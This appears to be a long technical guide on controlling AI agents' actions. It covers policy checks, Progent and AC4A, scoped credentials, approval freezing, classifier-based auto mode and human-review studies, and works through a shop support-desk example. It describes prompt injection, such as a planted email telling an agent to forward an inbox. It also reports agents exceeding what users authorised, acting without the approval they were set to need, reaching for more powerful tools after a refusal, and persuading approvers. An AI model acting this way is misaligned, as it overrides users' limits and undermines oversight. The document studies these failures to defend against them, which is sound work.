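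*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a single-use credential. Before issuing it, the system checks the agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human delegates, and reserves the amount against the per-transaction and total limits. The reservation keeps two agents from spending the same allowance.

Keeping a credential with an intermediary prevents an agent from copying it, but the agent can still misuse the intermediary. An intermediary that sends any mail the agent asks for has the same weakness as the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. The intermediary has to check each request against the task before it uses a credential.

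### One call through the policy check

Suppose the agent wants to request a refund of €40 on ticket 4471. The shop's policy has two rules for this tool:

```
forbid request_refund
    when customer is under fraud review

allow request_refund
    when ticket is assigned to this session
     and order is the order on the ticket
     and amount <= amount paid - refunds already requested
```

The check then runs as follows.

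1. *Request.* The harness passes on the tool name, the order number and the amount. It takes the ticket number and the identities of Ana and the agent from the session, because the model could write any ticket number in its arguments.
2. *Matching.* The check collects the rules for `request_refund` and fills in the actual values. It gets the amount paid from the payment record and not from the agent.
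3. *Deny overrides allow.* It tests the forbid rule first. This customer's account is under a fraud review, so the rule matches and the check refuses the call, even though the allow rule would also match.
4. *Default deny.* If no rule matches, the check refuses the call as well. This would happen if the agent called `export_customers`, for which the policy has no rule, or if it asked for more than the amount paid by a customer who isn't under a fraud review.
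5. *Log entry.* The check records the decision, whether it allowed or refused the call.

If the shop closes the fraud review the next day, the forbid rule no longer matches and the allow rule does, so the same request goes through.

Forbid rules always override allow rules, so an administrator who later adds a broad allow rule can't accidentally cancel a prohibition. The default also denies any tool a supplier adds until someone writes a rule for it.

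For this refusal, a useful log entry might contain:

- the principals: the support agent, acting for Ana
- the task: ticket 4471
- the call: `request_refund`, with the order number and €40
- the decision: refused by the fraud-review rule, with the policy's version number
- the sources: the customer's letter and the payment record

The first four items let Ana reconstruct what happened and dispute it. The last is the hardest to record, because the model draws on everything in its context and its explanations of which text prompted a call aren't reliable. The harness can at least list what the agent had read before the call.

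The agent must not be able to change the log. One common protection is to include in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so that deleting or altering an entry later breaks the chain. Logs also collect personal data from many systems, which makes them attractive to thieves, so Surapani and colleagues recommend removing sensitive values from the recorded arguments.

### Progent: a policy that can't widen by itself

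Writing such rules for every possible task would take too long. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a language model write the policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. The system checks each call in the order just described, applying forbid rules first and refusing by default.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model that writes the policy proposes letting the agent read emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack permission to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.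 The policy model reads this email too, and the instruction may lead it to propose permission to send email.

Progent handles this by treating wider and narrower policies differently. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The system accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To test this, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) searches for a tool call, including its arguments, that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change widens the policy and needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same between approvals. In the example, permission to read email needs approval, the limit on Slack recipients takes effect at once, and permission to send mail needs another approval. The solver checks only whether a change widens the policy, so whoever approves the change still has to tell a legitimate request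 from a planted one.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every widening accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic acceptance. Most of the attacks that still worked used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

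Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads any outside text. The approval rule contributed nothing to the 1.0% figure, because the test accepted every widening as a deliberate worst case. The 0% figure depends on approval by a reviewer who removes every inappropriate rule, which a busy user may not do. Only 6% of policy updates were widenings, which suggests that the reviewer's workload can be manageable. But the researchers had already allowed non-sensitive reading tools for all tasks, which probably kept the number down.

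GPT-4o is also an old model, and Progent has fewer attacks left to stop when the model itself is more resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. These tests measured planted instructions, not the ordinary oversteps that AuthorizationBench found to be more common. The same check would apply to those if the policy were narrow enough to exclude them.

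*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The approval rule answers the first objection only when someone reviews the updates that widen permissions. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes in its answers, or stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. If a user installs it as a proxy outside the agent, it can't check the agent's built-in tools, but developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code.

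By default, Progent's refusal message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish its task, but it may cause trouble because Yang and colleagues found that agents often react to failure by choosing a more powerful tool. The message is safe only if the policy also covers those tools.

### AC4A: permissions on resources

Progent attaches its rules to tools, so if three tools can read a calendar, a limit on calendar access needs three rules. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the resources instead. A permission is a pair consisting of a resource and an action, such as

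(Year(2026)::Month(June), read)

which covers every day in June, whichever tool the agent uses. A permission for the whole year would also cover June.

In AC4A, each application supplies two functions. The first takes a call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The second subtracts one of the agent's permissions from that set and returns what is left. AC4A repeats the subtraction for each permission the agent has and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent may read June's calendar events and asks for all events from 15 June to 10 July. The call needs permission to read both months, and subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A refuses the call and its dashboard shows the user that July is missing. AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to read June doesn't let an agent create an event there.

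Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June 2026, the agent could see that month but could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser. AC4A covered forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent saw the page.

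The demonstrations support the claim that one set of permissions can govern both kinds of agent. But the researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no attack or completion rates, so the demonstrations don't show how much protection the permissions give in ordinary use or how often they interfere with legitimate tasks.

AC4A's protection also depends on correct descriptions of each application. If the calendar's function reports that a call needs only June when it returns events up to mid-July, AC4A allows the call and exposes the July events. On web pages, anything that nobody has described stays visible, which is the opposite of default deny. This saves a lot of work describing headings and logos, most of which are harmless, but a redesigned page can reveal protected data until someone updates the description. Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep the system's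 most significant practical limitation.

Permissions in AC4A also last until someone removes them, so a user who lets the agent change one event on a given date has also let it delete another event on that date later. AC4A can't directly express a limit such as "checkout below $200", so enforcing the shop's refund rule would take extra work. For the support desk, resource permissions would suit access to customer records, and rules on arguments would suit refunds.

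The prototype includes a mode called "YOLO", in which a language model creates whatever permissions a refused call needs and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman describe the mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough. It removes the protection that Progent gets by making changes that widen permissions wait.

### What a policy can lose on its way to a token

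Even a correct policy can fail if the credential carries only part of it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The system correctly records a policy that permits only that content and that recipient. It then requests a token from the mail service, but the service offers only a general permission to send mail. The service checks the token correctly and finds it valid. The agent can now send the summary to Bob, or a confidential file to Alice, without any component breaking its own rules.

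Zhou and Zhang state what has to hold to prevent this:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The formula requires that the controls allow only effects that the approved policy permits. P is the approved policy, and M(P) is everything the organisation uses to enforce it, including tokens and checks. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that these controls allow. The function α describes those effects in the policy's terms, so that a request to the mail server becomes "send S to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

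In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "send S to Alice". The general token allows any content to be sent to any address, so the condition fails. If the mail service can check the recipient and content, the organisation can fix this with a token that specifies both. Otherwise, a gateway can hold the general token and use it only when the recipient is Alice and the message matches S. The token is still too broad, but the condition holds for the system as a whole, provided the agent has no other way to send mail, such as an API key forgotten in a configuration file.

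A program can check the condition only in fairly restricted cases. The policy and the tool descriptions must use a language simple enough for a solver, and α must include every resource or person that a call could reach. If Alice's address is a mailing list with twelve members, an α that translates it as "Alice" misses eleven recipients. For a limit such as "send once", the check must cover sequences of calls.

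Controls that block all mail also satisfy the condition, so an organisation has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that P was what the user wanted. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's sentence into structured rules, which she then reviews. If she writes that the agent must not touch "financial folders", she can check whether the resulting list includes the folder with the invoices. They don't consider natural-language limits reliable enough to enforce on their own, because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

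At Ana's shop, the executing service may send only approved text, and only to the address on the ticket. If the mail system can't issue a token with those limits, the service must hold one that can send anything, and a few lines of the service's code enforce the limits instead. The shop then has to protect that code and token as carefully as the policy, because an agent that could edit the code or read the token could write to any customer.

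## Designing the approval step

The shop's executing service pays any refund that has a valid approval, so it matters who gave the approval and exactly what they agreed to. The agent can propose almost anything, and with a weak approval step, the service would carry out those proposals.

### Who may approve

Approval is a separate permission. Omar can approve refunds because he holds the Refund Approver role; being Ana's supervisor wouldn't be enough. He also has to submit his approval through a channel that only approvers can use, such as a review page behind his own login. If a customer writes in a ticket that Omar has already agreed to a refund, the agent may treat the claim as true, but the executing service will block the refund because there is no approval on record.

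The agent can't approve its own proposals, because it would judge them from the same text that led it to make them. If a planted sentence leads the model to request a refund, it will probably also lead the model to judge the refund justified. Handing the decision to a subordinate agent doesn't help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subordinate agent receives the main agent's instructions as if they were the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and checks the subordinate's actions before it returns its results.

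Some products are less clear about who is approving. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but an administrator should test such a setting on a harmless action before relying on it.

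Whether the person who requested an action may also approve it depends on what the approval is meant to check. When Ana reads a draft reply before it goes out, she is checking that the agent did what she wanted, and she knows that best. Whoever approves a refund has to judge whether the shop should pay it at all. Ana already decided that it should when she had her agent request the refund, so Omar should make the decision.

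### From proposal to execution

Suppose the shop has closed the fraud review on ticket 4471, and the agent again requests a refund of €40 for the duplicate payment.

1. *Propose.* The agent submits the operation, the order number, the amount and a reason. No money moves.
2. *Freeze.* The system stores the exact action under a proposal number and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a detail. The agent can withdraw the proposal but can't edit it.
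3. *Show.* The review page shows Omar the target, the content and the effect of the action.
4. *Approve.* If Omar agrees, the system records his name, the fingerprint, an expiry time and a limit of one use.
5. *Execute.* The executing service loads the frozen action, checks the approval and pays.

Let x be the action that Omar approved, h(x) its fingerprint, e the expiry time and c the number of times the service has already used this approval. The service may run an action y at time t only if

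h(y) = h(x), t < e, c = 0, and the current policy allows y

The fingerprint prevents anyone from changing the €40 to €400 after Omar has reviewed the proposal. The expiry time limits how long the service can act on what he saw, which may no longer be true if the customer's bank reverses the duplicate payment itself, for example. The policy check covers changes before the expiry, such as a new fraud review. If Omar never answers, the proposal expires and the service pays nothing. The agent can work on other tickets while it waits for his answer.

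### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only the text of an action can't always tell what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a coding agent that wants to run `make clean && make` to remove old build files and compile a program again. The same command can delete only the build folder in one project but the source code and its whole history in another, depending on a project file called the Makefile.

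Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and reports what happened. A separate language model compares the report with the user's task. If it allows the command, the changes stay. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one recorded case, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had also read a file of credentials and tried to connect to outside addresses, so Caper blocked it. The raw trace of that command was 165 KB, but the report was only 3.4 KB, which is short enough for a person to read too.

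Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to meet a request does harm. Harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In another test, the harmful behaviour was hidden inside a tool that the command called, and the rates were 7.8% with Caper and 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The approver was a language model, so the results don't show how well people would use the same reports. Caper also can't reverse effects outside the workspace, such as a payment or a sent email, so the system has to work these out from its own records instead of trying them first.

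Omar's review page for the refund might show:

- target: the order, and the last digits of the card that will receive the money
- content: €40, with no message to the customer
- effect: the customer has paid €80 for a €40 order, and will have paid €40 after the refund
- earlier refund requests for this order: none

A conventional program should fill in these lines from the shop's records. The agent's own reason can appear underneath, labelled as the agent's. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated approver, because an agent could talk the approver into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had agreed earlier. A busy human approver may be just as easy to persuade.

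### When one approval runs twice

Suppose Omar approves the €40 refund and the service sends a request to the payment provider. The provider pays, but the connection drops before its response arrives. The service can't determine whether the payment went through, so it retries, and the customer receives another €40. If the service checks only for a matching, unexpired approval, both attempts pass.

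*Janus* (2026) describes a system for keeping verifiable records of what agents do. During evaluation, its developers found a failure. An audit had confirmed every decision as correct because it looked at each one in isolation. The paper concludes that the system has to tie an approval to the proposal, not to the attempt.

To prevent repeats, the service can keep a permanent count of executions for each approval. Before it contacts the payment provider, it changes the count from 0 to 1 in a single database operation that succeeds only if the count is still 0. If two copies of the service try at the same moment, only one succeeds. If the service paid first, a crash before it updated the count would leave the count at 0, and the service would pay the refund again after restarting. When the service updates the count first, a crash can leave a count of 1 and no payment. The customer then waits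 until somebody investigates, which is usually less harmful than paying twice.

The service still needs a safe way to recover from a dropped connection. Many payment providers accept a unique reference with each request and return the original result if the same reference arrives again. The service can use the proposal number as that reference, so that the provider treats every attempt as the same refund. If an outside service offers nothing similar, a person should check whether the action happened before anyone repeats it.

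The count of how many times an approval has been used also has to survive a session rollback. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose including this count and the approval's ID in each record of an action. They keep active approvals in a store that the agent can't modify, separate from its session history, because a harness sometimes rolls a session back to an earlier state. A rollback could reset a count kept in the session to 0 and make a used approval look new. Keeping approvals in the model's context is even less reliable. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which context compaction preserved, on average, only 17% of users' constraints. They also cite a study of existing agent logs that rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so nobody could use them to check whether an approval came before the action.

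A count doesn't stop the agent from submitting a second proposal for the same refund. The shop's limit wouldn't stop it on this ticket either, because the customer paid €80 and two €40 refunds don't exceed that. The customer would then get the order free. The system should therefore hold back any proposal that closely matches an open or completed one, and the review page should list earlier requests.

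### How often people catch a dangerous action

Even a well-designed review page is useful only if the approver reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of those single actions are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger.

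Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work in a specially prepared coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers caught it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model classifier decides whether each action may run. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

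The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people caught 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Person caught it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to pass both the classifier and a person would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 143 for human review alone and 937 for the classifier alone. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16, so those commands may also have been harder for people to spot.

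The figure of 943 assumes that either check can stop a command on its own. Many systems instead let a person override the classifier. In this study, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so an override could remove most of the protection. A warning from the classifier might have made the testers more careful, but the experiment didn't include one.

Testers also became less attentive during a session. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

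Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated the amount of harm in each session and assessed whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are a poor guide to how common such harm is overall. People who chose auto mode may also have differed from the others in experience or in the work they gave the agent.

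Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers leave the agent running for longer. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. A developer looking after her company's database would probably read more carefully, but even if she caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers, she would still miss almost half. Another claim in the same post was that none of 720 attempted attacks with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026), a programmer who had predicted that the poor security of coding agents would cause a disaster, wanted more independent confirmation of that claim.

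### What the classifier misses

In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also freely edit files within the project, where version control lets the user review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the results of those calls because they may contain planted instructions.

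The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it evaluates the action again with more reasoning. Anthropic tested this two-stage process on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

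The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many oversteps. The measured rate of 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The paper attributes this result to a much harder workload than Anthropic's.

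In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the repository's history, but the classifier may treat the remark as permission. Omar's approval avoids this problem because it names one frozen action, and the executing service compares fingerprints instead of interpreting his words.

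When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to a person. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. A project's settings files can't switch auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't loosen the approvals of whoever opens it.

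### Five ways to arrange approvals

An organisation can involve the approver at different points and for different actions.

| Design | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each call | Whether each action may run | Attention falls as prompts accumulate |
| Plan | Whether a list of steps may begin | The work may need steps nobody foresaw |
| Threshold | Whether an action beyond a fixed limit may run | Small actions can add up |
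| Exception | Whether to stop or reverse an action that will otherwise stand | Nobody may be watching |
| Classifier | Only the actions the classifier refers | The classifier may see consent where there was none |

Approving each call works for a few important actions, but at 400 replies a day, a reviewer would have to read 50 an hour for eight hours. Reading replies isn't the same as reading shell commands, but her attention probably wouldn't hold up all day.

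With plan approval, the approver makes one longer decision instead of many short ones. For ticket 4471, the plan might be to read the ticket, look up this customer, draft a reply and request a refund of up to €40. The system can turn the approved plan into the task grant, and the enforcement point then refuses anything outside it. This works only if the approver sees specific steps, because approving only "sort out the double payment" leaves the system with no limits to enforce.

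*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, gives an example of approval by threshold. By default, the platform's agents can read logs and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but they need confirmation before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a workflow. A write elsewhere could change the agent's own permission settings, so the limit protects the approval step. A threshold based on an amount also needs a limit on the total. Otherwise, an agent that may pay refunds of up to €50 without approval can pay out €2,000 in forty refunds.

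Approval by exception lets work continue unless someone objects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests letting agents take tentative actions before anyone approves them and rolling them back if permission is later refused. This suits edits to a draft or a test system. It can also work for an email if the system holds the message for ten minutes, but only if somebody is there to look at it in that time.

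The commercial products that Michael and Roesner examined offered few options between constantly prompting the user and having a model review actions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, offered no permission settings for it, and opened Gmail without asking. Codex let users switch its automatic reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once. The researchers also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic work, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. These products change quickly, so a buyer should check the current settings.

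Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used *Janus*, a testbed unrelated to the record-keeping system of the same name, to compare six ways of involving users in permission decisions. They tested each design in three scenarios with three simulated users, and none was best everywhere. Users' input could greatly improve security and privacy, and help from a model could reduce their mental effort, but a design that ignored fatigue gave a misleading picture. Simulated users make such comparisons easier, but they can't show how real people respond to a prompt.

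### When people write the rules themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three designs on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

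One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to them, including all 7 oversteps. The remaining participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
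| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Oversteps blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Oversteps approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote rules blocked the fewest oversteps. Its difference from the group that reviewed every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but its difference from the model's group did not. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 oversteps that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked. Every private-information action in the simulated day went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

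Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, so it isn't a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved a kind of overstep they had earlier said the agent should never commit. Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, so users' satisfaction with an approval screen is poor evidence that it protects them.

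The study doesn't explain why people who set their own rules approved more. They received prompts only for categories they had set to "ask", so participants didn't all see the same prompts. Nobody's real money or data was at risk. Some oversteps were also mild. When the agent asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of those asked to approve every action agreed, and many travellers would have welcomed the call.

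People asked to approve each action in this study still blocked 59.6% of oversteps, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. The people in this study made only 18 decisions, described in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the comparison supports using few prompts that describe consequences in plain language.

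### Which actions keep a human approver

A person should approve an action if a mistake would cause harm before anyone could reverse it and no fixed rule can reliably tell a good case from a bad one. If such a rule exists, a program will apply it more consistently than a tired reviewer.

| Class | Human approver |
|---|---|
| read | Not within the task grant, but a person decides whether to extend the grant |
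| write | For changes that staff may not be able to reverse in time, such as a new delivery address |
| approve | Always, since the agent never holds this permission |
| send | For free text to outsiders, but not for a fixed template sent to the address on record |
| publish | Always |
| deploy | For live systems, but not for an isolated test system |
| delete | Unless the agent created the item for this task or staff can restore it |
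| external call | For a new destination or confidential data, but not for fixed fields sent to a vetted service |

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its figures favour the classifier. A developer who sets aside ten minutes for one release can review it more carefully than a tester can review her fiftieth prompt. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but asking helps only if the user thinks about the question.

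For these actions, a classifier can check the proposal before it reaches the reviewer. If the classifier blocks the proposal, it should go no further, and anyone who wants to overrule the block should have to do so separately and give a reason. Anthropic's auto mode is similarly designed never to approve the most dangerous actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave the mode or run the command herself.

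The organisation also has to limit how many proposals each reviewer receives. If Omar gets 200 a day, asking him to concentrate harder won't help much, and he may try to switch the prompts off, as coding-agent users do with standing allow rules. The shop could look for proposals he always approves for the same reason, such as delivery updates with identical wording, and let a fixed rule handle them. That would leave him more time for refunds and unusual replies.

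## Worked example: a support agent that cannot send mail or change records without approval

This example follows ticket 4471 through the whole design. The customer, Clara, paid €80 for a €40 order, and she also writes in her letter that she has moved to 8 Lindenweg. The agent has to draft an answer, propose the new address and request a €40 refund. Under the role matrix, it can't send the answer, change the address or pay the refund itself. All names, times, amounts and limits are illustrative.

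### Gmail has no permission for drafts alone

The agent's mail credential should let it read mail and save drafts but not send them. Gmail doesn't offer such a credential, but Microsoft Graph does. Google describes its `gmail.compose` scope as "Manage drafts and send emails", and the other Gmail scopes that let an app create drafts also let it send. According to Microsoft, the Graph permission `Mail.ReadWrite` lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but sending requires a separate permission, `Mail.Send`.

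| Permission | Save a draft | Send | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | no | no | reading messages and settings |
| `gmail.compose` | yes | yes | managing existing drafts |
| `gmail.modify` | yes | yes | reading the mailbox |
| `gmail.send` | no | yes | nothing |
| Graph `Mail.Read` | no | no | reading messages |
| Graph `Mail.ReadWrite` | yes | no | reading, changing and deleting messages |
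| Graph `Mail.Send` | no | yes | saving a copy in Sent Items |

Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity, but these classes don't measure how much harm an agent could do. `gmail.send` is in a less strict class than `gmail.readonly` because Google reserves the strictest class for wide access to users' data.

An agent's access token can allow actions that its tools don't offer, so an administrator who checks only the tools can easily miss the problem. Google's Gmail server for the Model Context Protocol has nine tools, which search and read mail, manage labels, and list and create drafts. None of them sends mail. But setup requires the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` permissions, and `gmail.compose` allows sending. Setup also enables the ordinary Gmail API in the same project, so an agent that obtained the token could probably send mail through that API.

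A Microsoft Graph token that has only `Mail.ReadWrite` can't send mail, even if it leaks. Nobody can quietly add `Mail.Send` to it later, either. According to Nylas, a company that sells email connections to developers, an existing connection gains a new permission only after someone consents again.

`Mail.ReadWrite` still allows more than the agent's job requires. It lets the agent delete Clara's letter and, for now, change the text of mail the shop has already received. From 31 December 2026, changing the subject, body or recipients of anything except a draft will require a stronger permission that an administrator must approve, according to Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026). Ana relies on Clara's letter when she judges the reply, so a shop that uses Graph also needs something between the agent and the mailbox to protect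 the letter.

### A gateway that can only save drafts

The shop uses Gmail, so it puts a small conventional program between the agent and the mailbox. This gateway holds the `gmail.compose` token and the credential for reading mail, and the agent never sees either. It offers the agent two operations: `read_thread`, which returns the mail on the assigned ticket, and `write_reply`, which saves a draft. The gateway contains no code for sending, so no request from the agent can make it send mail. It runs on a separate machine, so the agent can't read its files.

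Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the fields for Google's draft tool, which include three kinds of recipient, a subject, plain and HTML versions of the text, and attachments, which the tool doesn't support yet. The shop's `write_reply` accepts only a ticket number, plain text and the numbers of any attached files.

The gateway takes the recipient from the ticket, so the agent cannot enter another address or add a blind copy, which a hurried reviewer might overlook. The gateway also rejects HTML, because an email can contain both a plain-text and an HTML version, and the two can differ. If the review page showed the plain-text version, Ana could approve one text while Clara's mail program displayed another.

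An attachment must be a file that the shop's own systems produced for this ticket, such as a corrected invoice. The gateway accepts links only to the shop's public help pages. It rejects links to files on Google Drive, which Google suggests using for large files, because whoever controls the file can change it after Ana has approved the link.

If staff don't need to see drafts in Gmail, the shop can store them in its help desk instead. The gateway then needs only `gmail.readonly`, and the service that sends the approved replies needs only `gmail.send`. This is safer because a bug in the gateway could no longer send a message. Many support teams work in Gmail, though, so the rest of the example keeps the drafts there.

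### From draft to dispatch

At 14:00 the agent calls `write_reply` with a draft telling Clara that her €40 is on its way back to her card and that her next parcel will go to 8 Lindenweg. The gateway adds her email address, saves the draft and attaches the corrected invoice. It also stores an exact copy of the message under a proposal number, with a fingerprint of the recipient, the text and the attached file. The fingerprint covers the file's contents, because a different file could have the same name.

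The review page shows Ana the full address, the text and the opened invoice. The shop has given her a separate role for approving replies. She approves the message at 14:05, and Omar approves the new address and the refund at 14:08.

The executing service sends approved replies using its own `gmail.compose` token. It holds this reply until it has changed the address and paid the refund, because the message won't be true until then. If the service sent the reply first and the payment then failed, Clara would have an email confirming a refund she hadn't received.

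### When the draft changes after approval

At 14:10 Clara notices that she wrote the wrong house number. She enters 18 Lindenweg in her account on the shop's website and writes to the shop to explain. The agent reads her message and replaces the draft with a corrected one at 14:11.

Whether Ana's approval covers the new text depends on what the approval recorded. Google's *Create and send draft emails* explains that a program can't edit the message inside a draft, only replace it. Each replacement gets a new message ID, but the draft's own ID stays the same. If the approval recorded only the draft's ID, the service would send the new text as though Ana had read it.

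The service compares the draft's current message ID with the one the gateway stored when Ana received the proposal. The IDs differ, so the service logs "changed after approval" and returns the reply to Ana with the new house number highlighted. She approves this version at 14:20. The change was harmless, but the service cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so it would treat a new bank account number the same way.

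If the IDs match, someone could still replace the draft before the service sends it. Google lets a send request include a new message along with the draft's ID, so the service includes its stored copy of the approved text. Clara then receives that text even if the draft has changed. The service accepts only a proposal number from the agent, because if it accepted text, the agent could send any message under an approved draft's ID.

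### When the mail server doesn't answer

Suppose the connection times out when the service tries to send the reply through Gmail. Gmail may have sent the message, may still be processing the request, or may never have received it. The service could check the Sent folder and resend the reply if it isn't there, which is similar to what careful agents do.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works by running nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes with six services, including mail, and injecting faults such as lost responses. When an action had taken effect and only the response was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, they repeated it in 56% of episodes, because they checked too early, found nothing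 and acted again.

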